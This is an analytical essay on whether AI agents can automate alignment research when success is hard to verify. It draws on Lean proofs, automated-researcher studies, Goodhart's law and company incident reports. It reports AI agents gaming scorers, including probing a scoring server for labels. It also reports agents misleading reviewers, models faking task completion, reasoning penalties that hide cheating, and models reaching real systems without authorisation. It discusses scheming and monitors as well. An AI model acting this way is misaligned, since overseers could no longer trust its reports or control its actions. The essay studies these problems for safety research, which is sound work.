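# Automating research without verifiable feedback, and what AI alignment can learn from fields that lack it

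## Feedback in research, and what alignment research lacks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including in situations that nobody foresaw. A system is misaligned when it pursues something else. The failure can be small, as when a coding assistant edits a test so that its broken program passes. Researchers worry most about scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. One leading proposal for keeping up with more capable systems is to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine and doubt this proposal in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Whether it can work depends a good deal on feedback, meaning whether anyone can find out if a given piece of research succeeded.

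### Why feedback matters

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a program that runs the code the model wrote, a person, or a second model that imitates people's ratings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on human ratings, and Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, hoped to extend it to harder work.

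This procedure can't distinguish a good attempt from one that merely scores well. Suppose the reward for an attempt y is r(y) = q(y) + e(y), where q is the real quality of the work and e is the scorer's error. Training increases r. If e is random noise, it averages out over many attempts, and the model still learns to raise q. But if the scorer always gives extra marks for confident prose, the model can earn the same reward by writing more confidently as by doing better work, and writing confidently is probably easier.

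Verifiable feedback is a signal that lets a researcher or a model tell easily and reliably whether a piece of work succeeded. In the terms just used, e is close to zero and each measurement of r takes little effort. Coding and mathematics offer such signals, and *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) names both as areas where models trained to reason at length had made rapid progress.

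Human researchers need feedback too, though a field can survive a lot of bad individual judgement if researchers eventually discover the mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. Bowkis and colleagues recall that physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are comparatively easy to test. Correction has worked less well in psychology, where firm tests are harder to devise.

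### A proof that anyone can check

The clearest recent example of verifiable feedback comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

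The criterion of success fits on one line. Take any complex number s at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero; if s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and is not 1, then its real part is 1/2. This statement was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, where experts had vetted it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, four things then had to hold:

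- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles, which dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem at the end of the code is the vetted statement and not some neighbour of it. Two independent tools compared the two.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, working on an inert export that malicious code in the original could not have touched.

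Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that two independent checkers got through the full proof, one in 27 minutes and 42 seconds and the other in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. The files are public, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. Nobody had to understand the argument to check it. There was no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish the theorem without explaining it.

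Some judgement is still needed even here, for the first and third items of the list. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed the four questions eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post prompted by OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, Buzzard counted around 38 results, out of 290 with code, for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one paper, about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, the headline theorem in the code is a corollary from partway through the paper. A checker can certify that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to decide whether it is the statement people cared about. Mathematicians had settled that for the Riemann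 hypothesis long before the proof arrived, whereas alignment has no such statement to check against.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues, following an earlier essay by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether they have been done well. Proving a theorem is crisp, and writing the code for an experiment mostly is too. A fuzzy task, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about how well someone has done it.

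Fuzziness alone need not be a serious obstacle. People find it hard to define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise buses easily, and their judgements are good training data. Hard-to-supervise tasks are a bigger problem. These are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so human approval does not show that the work is correct. For example, a team might deliberately train a small model to deceive, study it, and then have to decide how much the results reveal about a far more capable system that nobody deliberately trained to deceive. There is little reason to expect reviewers' errors on this question to cancel out. A milder version of the problem already occurs in ordinary agent work. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, reports that reviewers' ratings can track real progress surprisingly poorly, partly because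 runs in which the AI cheats and overstates its results achieve less but look better.

### Three ways to lack an answer

Feedback can be missing for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what might replace it.

In philosophy, there may be no accessible truth. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual when it has no ground truth that anyone can realistically reach and no widely accepted method for resolving it, though people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory is a conceptual question, while whether a certain chemical causes cancer is an empirical one, even if the study is hard to run. Many practical problems involve both kinds of question, because someone has to ask whether a formal definition captures the intuitive idea behind it. For example, a researcher who wants to measure honesty in a language model has to ask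 this about their definition of honesty before running any experiments.

A long-range forecast, such as a prediction made today about the economy of 2060, is true or false, but nobody can check it until 2060. That is too late to help decide whom to believe now or to train this year's model. Forecasters can instead answer shorter-range questions of a similar kind and hope that skill on these carries over.

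The last possibility is that a question has a true answer that researchers could get quickly, but getting it is too dangerous. For example, they could find out whether a very capable AI system is misaligned by releasing it with wide powers and watching what it does. If it is misaligned, the experiment may cause the catastrophe that the research was supposed to prevent.

### Direct feedback and safe feedback

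The fullest discussion of this last case is *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a short note Charlie Griffin wrote for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is, using drug testing as a comparison. Giving a new drug to patients is very informative about whether it works, but if it fails the patient is already dead. Experiments in a petri dish harm nobody, but they may not predict what happens in a human body. Every field of research has some options between these extremes, and the question is how good they are.

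For capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more able, Griffin thinks the middle is rather good. He imagines training an AI to be economically productive by having it maximise the value of a virtual trading account, a real one, or a whole company by any legal means. Each step is more direct and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk rises gradually, and even with the company a reckless developer could gather several rounds of feedback before anything stopped it. Fuzzy tasks also get feedback indirectly. Nobody can easily grade a document on company culture, but its effects might eventually appear in profits, and a research idea that is hard to assess by itself will eventually either raise a benchmark score or fail to. Griffin adds that automating capabilities research may well produce a dangerous system, and claims only that collecting the feedback is not what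 makes it dangerous.

Alignment may have no comparable middle ground. Developers cannot release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the disaster and then adjust its weights. The safe substitutes are also doubtful, because training a system to produce work that looks like good alignment research to human evaluators invites the systematic error described above. Griffin concludes that if the asymmetry persists while AI systems improve their successors, automated alignment could fail even though the problem was solvable in principle.

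How far one accepts this depends on how much studying present models reveals about superhuman ones, and on whether capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps. A reader of the note replied that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with ever smaller gaps between releases. This matters for the drug comparison because medicine has a step between the petri dish and general use, small trials in which a few volunteers take the same drug that later patients will take. Testing a weaker model resembles such a trial only if the stronger model is similar in the relevant respects. If the weaker model behaves well because it cannot yet do serious harm, or cannot yet notice that it is being tested, then testing it is closer to testing a drug in a petri dish.

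Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about at least part of the field. He treats much experimental work on alignment as normal science, which is harder to evaluate than tasks where the goal is to make a number go up, but which humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating. He worries about conceptual research, where people have to rely on just thinking about the question and the record of consensus is much weaker. He and Griffin disagree less than they first appear to. Normal science owes a good part of its record to later experiments that exposed earlier mistakes, so Carlsmith's optimism seems well founded for claims that researchers can test again on the models they have. It is less well supported for inferences from those models to much stronger ones, which are what Griffin worries about.

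### Three types of alignment work

"Automating alignment research" therefore covers jobs with very different access to feedback. Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three such jobs in *Three types of automated alignment work*, published in November by the research organisation Forethought.

Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments once there is some idea of what to measure. For example, an agent might test which training methods raise a score for honesty. The skills overlap heavily with those needed to automate capabilities research, so Cotton-Barratt expects this work to be automated anyway and sees little need to hurry it. There are already automated alignment researchers for problems that come with a score. These are agents that propose, run and interpret such experiments with little human direction.

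Conceptual alignment research is theoretical or judgement-driven work on what to aim for, how to measure it and what results mean. It is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress.

Direct alignment work is engineering, unlike empirical alignment work, which is science. It means making a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or supervising it while it trains. Cotton-Barratt thinks that in the extreme case, a system that already cares somewhat about being aligned could take a reflective part in its own further training. He admits that it would be hard to be confident that the system had started from the right place.

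Surprisingly, Cotton-Barratt counts the design of metrics as conceptual work, even though the people who run alignment experiments currently also build the benchmarks, and he grants that this is often the hardest part of their work. He does so because it is easy to imagine agents automating all the rest of empirical research without it, and because automating it would have different strategic consequences. The Lean example supports him, since running an experiment against a fixed metric is like checking a proof against a fixed statement, and choosing the metric is like deciding whether the statement is the right one. If cheap automated experiments come first, a good specification of what they should measure becomes more valuable.

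### The overall safety assessment, and guiding versus checking

All of this work must eventually inform a decision about whether to release a system. An overall safety assessment is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely a given AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. Bowkis and colleagues, who introduced the term, define it more narrowly as an estimate of the probability that the next generation of AI agent is not scheming, given the evidence. An assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report, or one person's considered opinion. The evidence consists of alignment proxies, which are measurable things, such as honesty tests, that researchers use in place of alignment because nobody can test alignment directly.

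A good assessment has to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. Calibration is easy to check for weather forecasts because there are thousands of them, but a developer releases few frontier systems. Suppose the developer puts the chance of scheming at 2%, and the system then behaves well. If the true chance were 20%, the system would still behave well four times out of five, so the good outcome is only about 1.2 times as likely (0.98/0.80) at 2% as at 20%. Even this calculation assumes that any scheming would have been detected. The assessment is therefore a hard-to-supervise task. Its decisive test is dangerous and its successes prove little, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in it could go unnoticed.

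Other fields have methods for working under such conditions, and AI developers could use them to guide research or to check it. A method guides research when developers use it to train or select the researcher, and it checks research when someone uses it to accept or reject finished work. Lean can do both, since its verdicts can reward a model during training and certify the model's final proof. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, also by Carlsmith, makes a related distinction between verifying an output and verifying the process that produced it. Training with a good guide is a reason to trust the process, whereas a check usually examines the output.

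A guide has to be quick and inexpensive, because training may call on it many thousands of times. It also has to withstand optimisation pressure, the push of training or selection towards whatever scores well, including errors that the scorer misses. A check can be slow and expensive, so a panel of outside experts who spend a month on one safety assessment could be a useful check, though it would be impractical as a reward. But a check stays independent only while its results stay out of training. If a developer keeps revising its automated researcher until the panel approves, the panel has become a guide, and the errors it misses now shape the work it is supposed to judge.

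## What automated researchers achieve when alignment has a score

Researchers can score attempts at some alignment problems, and AI agents have already scored higher than experienced people on these problems, although the comparisons so far have given the agents an advantage. Much of the evidence comes from two studies that Anthropic published in 2026.

### Recovering a performance gap

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale model of that situation, with a weak language model standing in for the people. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Ideally, the stronger model ends up much better than the weak one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find training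 methods that achieve this.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (m − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and m is the strong model's accuracy when trained by the new method. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could get 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

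The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the agents had 800 hours of work between them and were free to invent methods, but the difference is still very large. Each agent was given a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that without these starting points the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

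The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. On coding questions, where the task was to predict whether a program was right, agents ran the program against some tests. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server, which returned only an overall score, by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score went up. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The authors disqualified the entries they caught.

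Results outside the original task were mixed. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training infrastructure, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their way of drawing out the model's own preferences was too crude. They also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the datasets and models used to find them.

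### Ten alignment failures

If agents exploit the quirks of one test, an obvious remedy is to use several. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used several tests for ten kinds of misbehaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August.

Four agents first survey the literature and write up each relevant method as a short recipe. Five research agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel on one failure. In each round, an agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chooses a method, and describes it in a short paper before testing it, so that it can't invent a rationale afterwards. A monitor reads the code and blocks any method that uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model's answers. The agent then trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, a separate program scores the result, and the agent posts it to a shared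 forum before starting again. A run lasts up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

The agents know which benchmarks they are optimising but never see the test questions. A further benchmark for each failure stays hidden from them.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: caving to a user's stated belief | SycophancyEval (two parts), ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench |
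| Jailbreaks: obeying a disguised harmful request | HarmBench, JailbreakBench (two attacks) | StrongREJECT |
| Prompt injection: obeying instructions hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust (two parts) | InjecAgent |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI (two parts), InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games |
| Deception: stating known falsehoods under pressure | MASK (three parts) | DeceptionBench |
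| Hallucination: adding claims the source lacks | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits |
| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | PrivaCI-Bench questions on European data law |
| Reward hacking: exploiting a proxy for the real goal | Revealed-reward tasks, world-affecting reward tasks, rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics |
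| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, a test of stated confidence, AbstentionBench | SciQ |

For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes. They combine these fractions with a geometric mean, which makes it hard for a method to score well while neglecting any one benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its overall score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 53%.

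The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The top method on each leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied their selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They then tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one model generates adversarial scenarios and converses with the model under test. The conversations lasted one, three or five turns, and a judge rated the tested model's worst behavior in each. The selected methods did better than no training on almost every failure and at almost every length. This result is probably the most convincing in the study because Chen and colleagues didn't use Petri to select methods, though they did use the held-out benchmarks to choose among the leading ones.

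Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others. Three other teams each optimised one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods did no better on average than the untrained model on the benchmarks they had not optimised. Even with several benchmarks, much of the improvement in scores may have made the model little safer. On prompt injection, Petri's danger rating (from 1 to 10) was 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for the median method on the leaderboard and 2.1 for the winner. On deception, the winner was no safer than the median method. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so this is only weak evidence.

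They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, which they measured with tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following. This check was rather lenient, because with their sample sizes a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 percentage points before a method failed. Instruction-following fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 points or more in five of them. Each fall is within its margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all ten. Anthropic's claim that the fixes did not degrade capabilities therefore seems too strong.

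### Human researchers as rivals and as guides

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had each worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

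Anthropic's example of the result is deception, where the best methods from several agent runs closed an average of 85% of the gap and the proposals of six human researchers closed an average of 20%. It is fairer to compare the best method from each side, and on that measure the lead is much smaller. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal.

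Even that comparison gives the agents an advantage. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure, learned from each result and kept the best. Taking the highest of 150 noisy scores also somewhat inflates the agents' result. The study is good evidence that automated trial and error can beat a single expert attempt, but weaker evidence about who has better ideas. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were much the same. Both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

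Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human proposal to implement first and then improve, let 30 others choose their own direction, and found similar performance. In the April study, by contrast, assigned starting points helped a lot. This may be because all the August agents had read the same literature survey, which may have supplied what a human idea would have added. When five agents began with five different human ideas about jailbreaks, the extra diversity disappeared within about 20 attempts.

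### A weaker model training a stronger one

In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in a somewhat more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. In this trial, however, the score that guided the work came from Petri, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

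Cheating was less common than in April. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main study. In 26 of these, the agent had merely re-run the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent trying harder to cheat might tamper with the scoring or choose its runs selectively.

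They acknowledge other limits. Benchmarks and audits are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo. Researchers at the leading laboratories, with more time and better incentives, might have produced stronger ideas than the 28 recruits. And some failures may appear only during days of agentic work, in which case each round of feedback would take far longer than 30 minutes.

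### Choosing experiments

Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of research taste, an intuitive sense of which ideas will work, by trying a very large number of ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) directly measured one part of research taste, which is how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results when given a problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The Researcher, which is the model under evaluation, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so a model gains nothing from being a better programmer. The eight tasks come from AI research and development and include selecting training data and aligning a model against adversarial prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with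 the same Coder and the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

The main result is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert took to reach a score, divided by the time the model took to reach the same score. If the expert reaches a final score after the full 40 hours and the model passes it after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead ends its 40 hours with a score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn then average over runs and tasks.

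The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results, regardless of time taken, has doubled only about every 15 months.

So the agents' success does not come only from trying more things. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that they deliberately made their tasks easy to verify, with scoring that typically takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. On four tasks they also tried withholding the score, so the model had to work out for itself what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop is not statistically significant. The experts also had not faced the harder version, so the model's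 true disadvantage against them may be smaller. The drop is still the study's most relevant result for alignment, where researchers usually have to build their own measures.

In the transcripts, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. With a reliable scorer this habit mostly wastes computing time, but without one it could fill a research programme with false findings. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems to work on.

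### Where judgement lags

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested models on some of this harder-to-score work. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, adds that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, METR's researchers graded new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

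This is compatible with TasteVal, whose models had a known objective to maximise. Agents currently seem much better at optimising a given measure than at devising one, though these results don't show that the gap is permanent.

### Giving more questions a score

One response is to turn more of alignment into work that has a score. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, by Marks of Anthropic's alignment science team, argues for doing this with alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals or bad tendencies in a model. Researchers who design model architectures know what they are trying to do because they have trusted numbers to improve. Alignment researchers mostly lack such numbers, so a few prominent people decide what counts as progress, and newcomers don't know what to work on.

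Marks proposes measuring how often an AI auditor finds a flaw that researchers have planted in a model. Researchers could then give the auditor a new interpretability tool, see whether its success rate rises, and compare the tool directly with others. Planted flaws may differ from natural ones, and Marks worries about developing techniques that work only on deliberately flawed models. He suggests also using problems discovered after release, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. When he wrote, there was only one high-quality environment for open-ended audits, so there was not yet a reliable version of this score.

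A critic replied that great science produces new concepts, which no existing measure can compare with the old ones, and that machine learning researchers' devotion to numbers is partly why nobody understands these systems. Marks answered that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, as the atomic physicists did in 1945. The critic responded that the larger the advance, the harder it is to specify the right problem beforehand. Both points seem right, but for different kinds of work. A success rate is a good way to compare two auditing tools, but it can't show that auditors are looking for the wrong kind of flaw.

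*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes something broader, a large benchmark covering many kinds of safety research. Researchers would learn from it which tasks they can delegate to which models, and it might expose a model that deliberately underperforms on safety work. It would also give AI companies a leaderboard to compete on. frmsaul accepts that people would still have to decide which metrics are worth maximising and why, and that some questions are hard to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

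That decision had a large effect in Chen and colleagues' own work. In a separate week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission achieved 48.0, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.6. They rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. They had added a check for this in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safe. Without the check, the agents' best result would have been a less useful model with an excellent safety score. People knew to check for excessive refusal because the problem was already familiar. Chen and colleagues write that when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents would have nothing to optimise.

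## The argument that errors will pass unnoticed where there is no score

An agent with no benchmark to optimise can still optimise people's opinion of its work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead to catastrophe even if no AI system is plotting, because people would act on research that looks good but is wrong.

### The argument

The argument starts from a simplified plan for automating alignment. A developer builds a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N and human researchers study how to align Agent N+1, then produce an overall safety assessment of it. If the assessment is favourable enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which helps to assess Agent N+2, and people hand over more of the research each time. The developer hopes that if the steps are small, each agent can do the work needed to align its successor.

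This plan could fail because the first agent was already scheming and sabotaged the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though in that case the researchers would at least know. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They argue for another kind of failure, roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can assess an advanced system without making hard-to-supervise judgements, such as how much a test on a weak model reveals about a strong one.
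2. Agents trained on human approval will make systematic errors in these judgements, mostly of the kinds that reviewers miss.
3. These errors will be harder to find than errors in human research. They may not resemble human mistakes, there will be far more work to review, and some of the arguments may be beyond human understanding.
4. Most sciences correct their errors through further work. In alignment, an overoptimistic assessment can lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

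They add that agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, so ten favourable papers may provide little more evidence than one.

Assuming that no agent is scheming concedes a point to the plan's supporters. It also means that developers can't answer the argument just by getting better at catching saboteurs. Under the paper's definition, an agent that cheats on individual tasks is still non-scheming if it isn't strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

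### Judgement in routine work

The final verdict on a system clearly takes judgement, but Bowkis and colleagues also find judgement in tasks that look well defined. In automated red teaming, where an agent attacks a model to find its weaknesses, the agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. These small choices determine how much the experiment proves. Later, agents may invent the metrics as well as optimise them, while people act more like a funding body that reads the results of its grants. A flaw in one metric would then affect every study that used it.

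There is a little direct evidence that current models are weak at this. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This was only one task, and the result supports the claim that agents make such errors, but not that reviewers miss them, since METR's staff noticed the poor choices.

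### Goodhart's law

The reason to expect reviewers to miss errors is Goodhart's law. When people begin to optimise a measure, it usually becomes a worse measure of what they cared about.

Selection alone produces a mild version of this. Take the earlier formula for a score, r = q + e, and suppose that quality q and scoring error e vary independently around zero, with normal distributions and variances σq² and σe². The expected error in a piece of work that scored r is

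E(e | r) = r × σe² / (σq² + σe²).

If quality and error have equal variance, a winning score is on average half quality and half error, so choosing the highest-scoring work is still worthwhile. Training on the score is more dangerous, because the model can learn what causes the error and produce more of it.

Suppose reviewers read 100 papers by an agent, of which 20 have an obvious flaw that they always catch and 5 have a subtle flaw that they never catch. Training on the reviewers' verdicts then eliminates 18 of the obvious flaws and none of the subtle ones. The research has improved, since only 7 papers are flawed instead of 25, but the reviewers now catch just two in seven of the flawed papers, down from four in five. If a subtle shortcut is easier for the agent than doing the work properly, training will also add subtle flaws while it removes obvious ones. Bowkis and colleagues claim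 only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than comparable human research.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a well-known case of a measure that works as a check but fails as a training target. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Current models that are about to misbehave often state their intention there, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch them. Carlsmith cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalising bad intentions in the reasoning during training hid the cheating without removing it. A model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing about it, and training based only on the reasoning rewards both equally, so reasoning that looks innocent is no longer good evidence that the model is behaving well.

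Developers know about this danger but don't always avoid it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's disclosure in August that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game published alignment benchmarks.

### Errors in current models

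As evidence, Bowkis and colleagues cite results from coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of attempts. Both models are now several releases old, and the tasks are an extreme case because there was no honest way to succeed. But some alignment questions may be similar, in that the only honest answer is "we can't tell yet".

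The rates are lower on more ordinary work. In the August study of ten alignment failures, the monitor flagged 2.4% of the agents' methods. Cheating looks more common on longer tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-generated summary of it, models cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. Of 44 incidents, about 25 involved deception, and five could have fooled a closer review. The studies measured different things, so they don't show whether cheating is becoming more or less common.

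Motivated reasoning is a subtler fault that may matter more for research. It is one of two alignment problems that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names in explaining several incidents in which Claude models had accessed real computer systems without authorisation during security tests. The other is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A monitor can look for forbidden actions such as reading an answer file, but motivated reasoning in a research paper might involve none, only a series of interpretations that each favour the conclusion the agent was biased towards.

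All of this shows that models oversell and cheat, but the argument also requires that reviewers miss a good share of it. The evidence for that is much weaker, because every case on record is one that somebody found. Greenblatt's observation that cheating runs often look better to reviewers than honest ones is suggestive. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better test, in which a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a blue team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. This would measure the share of errors missed, at least among those that somebody thought of hiding.

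They also cite models that produced convincing but false mathematical proofs in 2025. This is now much less worrying for any proof that comes with Lean code, because a false one will not compile. Mathematicians can now catch such errors without relying on the model's honesty or the reader's attention.

### Unfamiliar errors and unread work

The claim that AI errors will look unlike human ones rests mostly on examples. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, but anyone who noticed it could fix it in seconds. Other errors would be harder to notice. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so they might also recognise a test from features that no human reviewer would think to examine. Both examples are plausible, but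 it is still unclear how common such errors are.

There is better evidence about volume. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during security tests that were supposed to be offline. It found three incidents. Because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly, it relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed a relevant set of transcripts. Staff found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

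The second search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but is weaker evidence that it would find incidents of an unfamiliar kind. Nobody could have read 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic had to use its own model to review its own models. The gap in the first search was found because an outside evaluator was about to receive the files, which was partly luck.

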